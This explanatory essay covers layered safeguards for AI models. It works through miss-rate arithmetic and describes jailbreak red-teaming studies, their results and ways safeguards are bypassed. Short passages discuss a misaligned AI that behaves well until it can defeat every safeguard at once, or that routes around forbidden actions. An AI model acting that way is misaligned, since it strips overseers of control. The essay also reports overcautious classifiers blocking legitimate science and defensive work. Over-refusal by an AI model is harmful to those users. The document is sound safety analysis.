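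Many safeguards probably have both a threshold and diminishing returns, in which case the best number of layers depends on the budget. Suppose the first two units spent on a layer achieve nothing, and later units follow the diminishing pattern. With six units, one layer misses 20% and two equal layers together miss 25%, so one layer is better. With twelve units, one layer misses 9.1% and three equal layers together miss 3.7%, so three layers are better than one.

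Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, reach a similar conclusion about much larger risks. They write the probability that a given danger causes human extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents recovery. Because returns diminish, they recommend spreading a large enough budget over all three defences. They add that this tends to be the best policy only for someone who can spend relatively much in total.

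Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also advise planners to ask which probability they can halve the most times, not which one they can reduce by the most percentage points. Suppose one layer misses 90% of attempts and another misses 10% of those that remain, for a joint miss rate of 9%. Reducing the first layer's miss rate by ten points, to 80%, lowers the joint rate to 8%. Reducing the second layer's by only five points, to 5%, lowers it to 4.5%. The weakest layer is therefore not always the one to improve, and sometimes almost nothing can improve it. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, there might be almost no way to keep the damage from becoming global, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

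Their model leaves out how work on one defence can weaken or strengthen another. The case for concentrating effort in one layer is also stronger when layers tend to miss the same things. With constant returns, a correlation of only 0.1 between the misses of two three-unit layers raises their joint miss rate from 1.6% to 2.7%, while the miss rate of one six-unit layer stays at 1.6%.

### Repeated attempts

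The joint miss rate, m, is the chance that a single attempt gets past every barrier, but for the gravest harms the public cares whether anyone ever succeeds. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

Even at a joint miss rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer cuts the attacker off after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. To get the same 2% over 1,000 attempts, the developer would have to lower the joint miss rate fiftyfold, to 0.002%. Another independent layer that misses 10% of attacks would lower it only tenfold.

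Limits on attempts are also where a weak layer can do the most good. Imagine a monitor that notices only 5% of failed attempts, but each time it does, the developer shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker can keep trying until either a success or an alert ends the attack, so

chance of success = m ÷ (m + (1 − m) × d)

where d is the chance that the monitor notices a failed attempt. With m at 0.1% and d at 5%, the attacker's chance is again about 2%. If the monitor merely blocked a random 5% of attempts and let the attacker carry on, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would fall only from 63% to 61%. The same feeble detector is nearly worthless as a barrier and very valuable as an alarm.

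This works only if shutting someone out ends the attack. People can open new accounts, switch to another company's model or practise on a private copy of a system that anyone can download. A limit on each attacker also does little against many attackers. If 100 people make 20 attempts each, there is about an 86% chance that at least one succeeds.

Honest users can also lose their accounts to false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and a single alert closes an account, someone who makes 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of losing their account. A developer would probably want several alerts or a human review before closing an account, which gives attackers more tries.

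### Layers that add faults

An extra layer can also cause an accident, as one did in October 1966 at Fermi Unit 1, a Michigan reactor cooled by liquid sodium. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes how the reactor's designers worried that molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel during a meltdown and restart the chain reaction. Late in the design, they added metal guides to spread the fuel out, with zirconium liners to protect the guides from the heat. Two of the liners came loose, and the sodium carried them up against the core, where they obstructed the coolant. Two fuel elements partly melted. Workers later removed the guides because they had no useful safety function.

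Software has similar failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for a program that watches its customers' computers for intruders. The update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* reports that it disabled more than 8.5 million Windows machines.

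These cases suggest a limit on how many layers are worth having, though they don't show that extra layers usually do harm, because layers that work don't lead to accident reports. Each new layer stops fewer harmful attempts than the last but may cause just as many failures of its own. Suppose a system faces 1,000 harmful attempts a year, and each independent layer misses 10%. The first layer stops 900 attempts, the second 90, the third 9 and the fourth 0.9. If every layer also causes one failure a year as serious as a successful attempt, the third layer is still worth adding but the fourth is not.

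People can be redundant layers too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities, but Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could backfire. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three proposed causes: common-mode error, such as when a guard who secretly works for the attackers undermines all the others; social shirking, where guards may make less effort because they expect their colleagues to do the work; and overcompensation. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simple security system supported two of the three hypotheses.

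Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the result depends heavily on how quickly each guard's effectiveness declines. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. He also tried a model in which a lone guard is 10% effective, but each additional guard, up to the tenth, makes everyone 1.2 times as effective. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack, calculated from these assumptions.

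| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 23% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 69% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | 99% |

Bunn thought guards might become more effective in greater numbers. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay and fight if they thought they could win. With a larger force, a plant can also require two people to be present for any critical task, which makes betrayal harder.

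None of these curves comes from data, and Bunn recommended mock attacks to find out which is closest to the truth. AI developers can run the same kind of test more cheaply, by attacking a system with and without the extra layer. They can also ask what happens if the new layer breaks. Lochbaum thinks that asking this question could have prevented the Fermi accident.

### Layering as an excuse for weak barriers

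Safety engineers add a second barrier because even an excellent first one can fail, and they still treat any weakness in the first as a fault to repair. Critics of layering often picture a developer who adds many weak safeguards to avoid building a sound one, but a safety engineer would not accept layering as a reason to build weak barriers.

Nuclear safety follows this principle. The IAEA report describes five levels of defence, from careful design and construction, through control of abnormal operation and then of accidents, to emergency response outside the plant. Having several levels does not justify running a reactor when one is missing. Preventing accidents also takes priority over limiting their consequences, because a plant becomes less predictable once it leaves normal conditions.

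Sometimes engineers have to depend on one strong barrier. The report's example is the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, against which independent levels of defence may not be feasible. Designers then take extra precautions with the vessel itself, such as choosing its materials carefully, inspecting it regularly and making it stronger than they expect to need. An AI developer might take similar care with the computers that store a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because theft of the weights would remove every safeguard that depends on the developer's control of the model.

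The engineer's reply is correct about what layering is supposed to be, but it doesn't settle how an AI developer should spend a limited budget. Nuclear engineers can insist that each layer be strong because they mostly know how to build strong ones. AI developers often don't, and several mediocre safeguards may be all they have. The lack of better options is a reason to use these safeguards, but it doesn't show that the system is safe.

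### Accidents, human attackers and misaligned AI

The case for layering is strongest for accidents. An AI agent that misreads an instruction and tries to delete the wrong files doesn't time the attempt for when the backup system is down. Overlapping failures still occur, and the IAEA report warns that a fire, flood or earthquake can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. But designers can do a lot about such shared causes, for instance by keeping duplicate safety systems physically apart.

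Accidents can still happen when an agent acts many times. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance per action of making a harmful mistake that gets past every check, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a million actions. A busy system might perform that many in a short time, so developers also need ways to undo the damage.

Layering is less reliable against human attackers, who search for the gaps in it. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a layered system they had built from openly available models. It stopped every conventional attack on a set of catastrophic-risk questions but failed 71% of the time against an attack designed for layered systems. The models were probably much smaller than commercial ones, so the 71% is weak evidence about any particular product. On the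 other hand, the researchers allowed their filters a false-positive rate of 15%, which would be too high for most products. They still consider defence in depth a sound principle.

The value of a stack depends heavily on who attacks it, as the 0% and 71% figures show. Nuclear regulators account for this by specifying a "design basis threat", the number and capabilities of the attackers that a facility must be able to defeat. Bunn notes that a guard force that reliably stops three well-trained attackers may be grossly inadequate against ten. Deciding which threat to prepare for is a political choice about cost and residual risk (the risk that remains with all safeguards in place).

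An AI company could make a similar choice explicit. Several weak layers may be enough to stop people who give up easily. But weak layers, however many there are, are unlikely to replace one that is very hard to break when the attackers are a government's hackers, who have the resources to study every layer and find a way past each. Weaker layers can still help the strong one by detecting an attack early or slowing it down. Bunn similarly points out that guards cannot stop an attack that nobody detects or that ends before they arrive.

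The case for layering is weakest against a highly capable misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and is very good at finding ways to achieve them. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that if developers forbid the action such a system rates highest, it may choose the most similar action they forgot to forbid. Each new rule then changes the form of the bad behaviour without removing its cause. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares the problem to computer security, except that the designers may face something smarter than themselves.

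A limit on attempts would also protect less well against an AI that understood its safeguards. A human attacker who keeps failing gives the developer warnings, but such an AI might behave well until it expected to get past all the safeguards at once. The small joint miss rate calculated for ordinary attempts would then be a poor guide to whether that attempt would succeed.

Adding up defences can also be misleading when they cover different domains, because an attacker may need to get past only one of them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers defences in several domains, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure. It finds layering the most promising approach to existential risks from advanced AI, but concludes that a hostile AI could defeat the whole defence by winning in any one domain that was sufficient for a takeover. Defences in such domains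 are not layers in the sense used so far. If three of them each independently held with 90% probability, all three would hold only 73% of the time. Adding a defence closes one more route to takeover, but a strong defence in one domain cannot make up for a weak one in another.

Some critics also worry that layers will distract researchers from aligning AI systems with their developers' intentions. Alignment is so difficult that people may prefer to build smaller safeguards that are each useful but leave it unsolved. The worry seems reasonable, though many of the people who build filters and monitors would not otherwise be working on alignment. Nobody can promise to solve it before more capable systems arrive. Until then, layers may catch misaligned systems that still make mistakes, and may let researchers use today's AI more safely to help solve the problem. It is unknown how capable a system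 must be before layers stop helping in these ways.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* offers a compromise. For example, developers should first try to design an AI that would be safe even without an airgap (a physical separation between a computer and the internet), and then build the airgap anyway. Reactor designers treat the concrete containment building the same way. They plan for the core never to melt, and they don't use the building as a reason to accept a less safe core.

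## How is the strength of an imperfect safeguard measured?

The calculations so far have used invented miss rates or rates from small studies. People who test real products measure strength in several ways, and the results can differ quite a lot. They count how many harmful requests on a fixed list get through. They time how long experts take to defeat the safeguards, or estimate what that would cost. They also check how much a successful attack unblocks and how fast the developer can fix the weakness.

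### Miss rates on a fixed test

The simplest test is to send a model a list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. This takes little effort, anyone who has the list can repeat it, and it scores all models on the same scale.

Repeating the test matters because safeguards change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign, that the organisation now runs regularly on models from ten developers. Most scores changed little between early October and early November 2026, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

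Testing a system with undisguised harmful requests reveals little about how it handles disguised ones. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, therefore tests systems with and without well-known jailbreaks and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". The gap can mislead on its own. A model that answers 60% of harmful requests normally and 65% under attack has a smaller gap than a much safer model that goes from 1% to 11%.

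Developers are also most likely to have fixed well-known jailbreaks, and published test items can end up in a model's training data. Gray Swan keeps the test items for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private. The table shows some of the newest results as of December 2026. The first two columns give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The third uses the biological figure to calculate the chance that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed if the attempts were independent.

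| Model | Chemical misuse, one attempt | Biological misuse, one attempt | Biological misuse, at least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 96% |

The last column is only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent. But iAfrica reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

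A miss rate per attempt also averages over very different attackers. In a public challenge that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If everyone had made the average of about 1,260 attempts, each with a 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people (26%) did, with an average of 133 successes each. Either a minority of participants made most of the attempts or some were much better at breaking the models, and probably both.

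### Expert time

Testers can also measure how long skilled people need to break a safeguard. The red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute tests systems by trying to make their safeguards fail. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which its leader, Xander Davies, describes in *State of Jailbreaks* as recipes that consistently get harmful and accurate information out of a model, enough to carry out a process that takes many exchanges with the model. His team had eventually broken every frontier model it tested.

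The time needed to get past a model's safeguards has changed a great deal. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, though only for certain kinds of request. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

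A single time for a model can mislead, because companies protect some subjects much better than others. Davies says his team needs only about 10 minutes for requests outside the subjects that companies have worked hardest on. Times also differed by company, from around 30 minutes to around five hours for the latest models when he spoke.

Luck also affects how long a model takes to break. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work. If testers timed two equally strong models once each, one would take at least ten times as long to break as the other about 18% of the time, and at least 40 times as long about 5% of the time. A tenfold gap is therefore weak evidence that one model is stronger until several people have tried each one.

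The time experts take to find a jailbreak also depends on their experience. Davies's team had two years of practice when he gave his talk, and a beginner would presumably need longer. But once somebody publishes a jailbreak that took six hours to discover, a beginner can copy it in minutes.

### Cost, and FAR.AI's leaderboard

Replacing the expert with a program makes the search easier to repeat and lets testers estimate its cost. FAR.AI did this for four leading models in July 2026, running the same 1,500 attacks against each (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known techniques, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

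The researchers tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then tried the promising ones on 24 others, and ran only those that passed both rounds on all 72.

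| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Grok 4.5 cost only $24 to break in cyber, its weakest domain. Expertise made a large difference where there were weaknesses to find. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. But the expert mostly had more success against the same weak points rather than finding new ones, so even a cheap random search gives a fair idea of where a model is vulnerable.

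A newer model isn't necessarily safer in every domain. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its leaderboard is "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be the most effective against strong safeguards but cost much more to run. It also tested only conversations, not agents that use tools. A model that passes has therefore withstood only a basic set of attacks, while one that fails can be broken by techniques its competitors already defend against.

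The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they compare how hard different models are to break and don't estimate what a criminal would pay. The $14,000 lower bound for Claude Fable 5 also depends partly on how long the researchers searched. If they had run 10,000 random attacks on the model and again found nothing, the bound would have been roughly ten times higher with the same safeguards.

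The test may also have missed some jailbreaks that it did try. An AI system graded the answers. Timm and colleagues checked 600 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had wrongly reported success in 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the 75% threshold. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the threshold.

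The grader overlooked about a third of successes in biology, so if its errors were spread evenly, even a perfect jailbreak would fall short. The errors can't be quite that even, since the test found ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, and the biological zero for Grok 4.5 is somewhat doubtful. Timm and colleagues found similar error rates for the two models where they could measure them well, and they don't think the errors affect the ranking.

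The test conditions were nearly identical for all four models, but the reasoning settings differed. Grok and Gemini ran at their highest setting, while the first round of tests on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a medium one. A higher setting generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have put Claude and GPT, which did best, at a disadvantage.

### Breadth

The leaderboard counts only broad jailbreaks, because an attacker with a narrow one may have to start again for each new question. Suppose a harmful project requires answers to 20 questions. An attacker who spends five hours finding a universal jailbreak might get answers to most of them, whereas finding 20 narrow ones at an hour each would take 20 hours. FAR.AI's expert-guided jailbreaks were also broader in that many more of them worked in three or more domains.

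Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes between broad jailbreaks that unblock a wide range of harmful behaviour, narrow ones that unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and minor ones that only obtain answers the company had blocked as a precaution. Breadth is also one of the criteria in the company's draft severity scale for jailbreaks.

But a count of unblocked requests gives them all equal weight. An attacker who already knows 19 of the 20 answers needs only a narrow jailbreak for the last one. A cut-off also exaggerates small differences. An attack that works on 74% of requests doesn't appear in FAR.AI's totals, though it would be nearly as useful as one that works on 76%.

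### Time to repair

Testers keep finding ways to bypass safeguards, so a safeguard's strength also depends on how long each bypass keeps working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

Two cases from 2026 give some idea of how long developers take to respond to a reported weakness. In June, after a reported bypass led to the temporary suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier in a little over two weeks. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. In the autumn, SecureBio reported a weakness in an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and received updated versions a week later.

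These times start when the developer learns of the problem. If attackers had already used a jailbreak for three months, the system would have been exposed for three and a half months by the end of a two-week repair. If a developer takes two weeks to fix each jailbreak and attackers then take two weeks to find the next, the system is vulnerable half the time. The 99% figure also applies to only one technique, and attackers can look for another.

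FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that a developer who has released a model's weights for anyone to download cannot patch the copies. So a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working indefinitely.

### What "no failure found" proves

The two zeros in FAR.AI's table are good results, but they don't show that no universal jailbreak exists. If each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

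upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Zero successes in 300 trials therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on the true miss rate. If the rate were higher, 300 failures in a row would have been unlikely, but a rate of 1% remains possible. The table shows what that rate would mean for an attacker who makes 100 attempts.

| Trials, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the miss rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
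|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

If the true success rate per attempt is at the upper bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who want to rule out a success by people who will try a million times therefore have to make far more than a million attempts.

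FAR.AI tried 1,000 random attacks out of the more than 100 million its program could have assembled, and none was a universal jailbreak. This puts the upper bound at about 0.3% of the possible attacks, so there could still be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among them, though many would be near copies of one another. The result does show that the tested model is not as weak as Grok 4.5, against which 1,000 failures in a row would be practically impossible.

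The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which they seldom are. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 20 attacks, each tried on 15 requests. If an attack that fails on one request nearly always fails on the others, the testers have learned little more than they would from 20 trials, for which the upper bound is 14%.

A larger sample doesn't help with attacks of a kind that nobody tried. Two days before FAR.AI published its leaderboard, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%. Cisco's researchers may not have tested the same versions as FAR.AI, and getting some potentially dangerous answers is easier than finding a universal jailbreak. Still, someone who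 had read only about FAR.AI's two zeros might well have expected Cisco's success rates to be lower.

The AI Security Institute's red team eventually broke every frontier model it tested, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. If a test finds no successful attacks, the sensible interpretation is therefore that the testers stopped before they found one. The most useful thing to know about such a test is how hard they looked.

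### Testing layers singly and together

Layers of safeguards miss some of the same cases, so testers have to test the complete product to find out how often all the layers miss the same case. But if they test only the complete product, they can overlook a layer that does nothing.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same model with different safeguards switched on. In one test, the model was asked for help with evading screening, the checks meant to keep dangerous biological material from people who might misuse it. With all the production safeguards on, every version refused. With the separate classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, although earlier models had refused in the same situation. The product had been relying almost entirely on its classifiers to block these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version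 that refused every request without the classifiers.

Two products can have the same joint miss rate but depend on the classifier to different degrees. In hypothetical product A, the model answers 10% of harmful requests, and the classifier misses 1% of those. In hypothetical product B, the model answers every harmful request, and the classifier misses 0.1%. Both have a joint miss rate of 0.1%, and both would probably get through 300 trials without a failure. If the classifier breaks down or someone finds a way past it, A answers 10% of harmful requests and B answers all of them.

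FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results both with and without their safeguards. The results without safeguards show what a model could do for someone who got past all of them, and the results with safeguards under attack show how likely someone is to get past them. If a company publishes only a low score for the finished product, readers can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are hiding it.

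### False positives

A safeguard that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, so a miss rate means little without a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocks. Testers often measure the two rates separately or leave out the false-positive rate. Scale AI, which developed a benchmark that measures both, says that safety evaluations rarely balance robustness against usefulness.

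The problem is worst when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 50,000 |
| Allowed | 5 | about 9,950,000 |

The classifier classifies about 99.5% of requests correctly, but only about one in 527 of the requests it blocks is harmful. Catching all 100 harmful requests would hardly change this ratio. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier would have to wrongly block no more than about one harmless request in 105,000.

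Most classifiers give each request a score and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and the number of harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one usually rises. If a lower threshold caught 99% but wrongly blocked 2%, it would stop four more harmful requests and about 150,000 more harmless ones. That is 37,500 harmless requests blocked for each of the last four harmful ones, compared with about 530 for each of the first 95. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm those four requests would do.

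A second check can improve the tradeoff. Suppose a slower, more thorough system reviews only the 50,095 blocked requests, releases 95% of the harmless ones and keeps 95% of the harmful ones blocked. About 2,500 harmless requests then remain blocked instead of 50,000, but about 10 harmful requests get through instead of five.

### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made this trade deliberately with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The company considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, so its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this practice a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

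Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and professionals do, such as testing a network by breaking into it. They should allow plainly benign work, such as debugging. The margin is mostly in the fourth category, low-risk work that is more often defensive, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them.

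The margin reduces misses in two ways. A harmful request that looks a little more innocent than it should is still blocked, and a jailbreak that shifts the boundary slightly may only release answers from inside the margin. Anthropic says the latter happened with the bypass reported in June, which produced a list of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code to exploit one. When the company tested less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could produce the same code. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, though the company names the models it used for comparison.

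The burden of false positives falls on people with legitimate questions. The classifier that Anthropic added after the June report flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the company's early data showed the classifiers triggering in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but nobody outside the company had verified that figure.

An average like that doesn't show how unevenly the blocks are distributed, and it is nearly irrelevant to someone who mostly asks about biology or chemistry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93%, the second-best result. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 56% and ranked 94th.

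A safeguard sometimes hinders people who are working to prevent the same harm. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so most users still get an answer. This makes each false positive less harmful, which justifies a wider margin. It doesn't help people who need abilities that only the stronger model has.

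The margin was wider still in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules about what is harmless, which cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

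Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic says the retrained version still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research that could serve harmful or legitimate purposes. It reported how much blocks fell but not the miss rate before and after retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a narrower margin.

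## How much harm does partial protection prevent, and when is that enough?

Two safeguards with the same miss rate can prevent very different amounts of harm, depending on how many people try to misuse the system, how much it would help them and how much damage they would do if they succeeded. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might combine these quantities in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. The example concerns an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and it aims to show that the expected harm stays below a threshold the developer has chosen.

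### From effort to expected harm

The developer asks experts on the danger to write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them. Each member's results form a curve showing how many requests the assistant had answered after a given amount of time. A partly helpful answer counts as a fraction of one, based on how much it helps compared with what the same model would say without safeguards.

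The red team has to be at least as good as the attackers, or the curves will make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues therefore want contractors who are skilled at evading safeguards, earn a bonus for succeeding and own no shares in the company. The red team can also start with the easiest requests, which real attackers often can't do.

Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would learn little about the other safeguards. During the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them but leaves their accounts open, and adds the delay a ban would have caused to their recorded time. A second red team measures that delay by trying to get past the identity checks.

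An "uplift model" then converts these times into harm. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from access to an AI system, over what other tools already allow. The model needs seven inputs:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year (a) | Expert judgement |
| Damage per successful attempt (D) | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers are willing to spend | Expert judgement |
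| Chance of success after a given time, without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| The same chance with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| Requests an attacker makes per day with an unprotected assistant (Q) | Experts, using the same tests |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, E(r) | Red-team tests |

The basic equation is

expected harm per year = a × D × average chance of success

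The average is taken over attackers, who differ in how long they will keep trying. If p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of the time attackers spend, then

average chance of success = ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Without them, r requests take r ÷ Q days. With them, the attacker needs E(r) more days to make the same progress:

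p_protected(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r ÷ Q)

Suppose an attacker would need 30 days to make 150 requests to an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes another 30 days. The attacker then needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success they would have had after 30 days without safeguards.

The table works through an invented case in which safeguards double the time needed at every stage.

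| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without the assistant | Success with it unprotected | Success with it protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 20% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 8% | 29% | 14% |
| Average | | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.8% |

If there are ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year without the assistant, $500 million with the unprotected version and $180 million with the protected one. The protected assistant therefore adds $80 million a year in expected harm.

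These safeguards remove all the uplift for people who give up after a month, but only about 71% of it for people who keep going for a year. The most patient tenth of attackers account for 58% of successes with the unprotected assistant and 78% with the protected one.

### Updating the estimate after release

An estimate made before release can quickly go out of date, because far more people can look for jailbreaks and share them after release. Clymer and colleagues propose keeping the red team working for as long as the assistant is available, with access to any jailbreak an attacker could find or buy. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the threshold, the developer would have a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

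They chose one month arbitrarily, but they describe how to check whether it is short enough. They simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. The risk took three months to exceed the threshold because the simulated attackers still needed time to carry out their projects, so a developer who reacted within one month would have been in time.

That works only for slow harms. If a jailbreak allowed someone to cause a disaster within days, a month would be too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case as an open problem. The developer also has to notice the jailbreak in time. Once it has, repairing the safeguards within a month seems achievable, judging by Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

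### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false. They argue that a developer can still make each one conservative, so that the model overstates the risk. Some assumptions are harder to make conservative than others.

The example assumes that the number of attempts stays the same whether or not the assistant is available, which is doubtful. An assistant that makes a difficult crime look feasible could lead people to attempt it who would never have tried otherwise. If attempts rose from ten to twenty, the protected assistant would add $260 million of expected harm a year instead of $80 million.

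The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. A real attacker would probably use jailbreaks only for the few answers that were hardest to find elsewhere. The attacker could then lose much less time to safeguards than the model predicts and still get nearly as much uplift.

The safety case covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It also relies on expert assessment that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping them along one particular route. If the experts have overlooked another route, or a skilled team that would need only one answer, the calculation leaves out the resulting harm.

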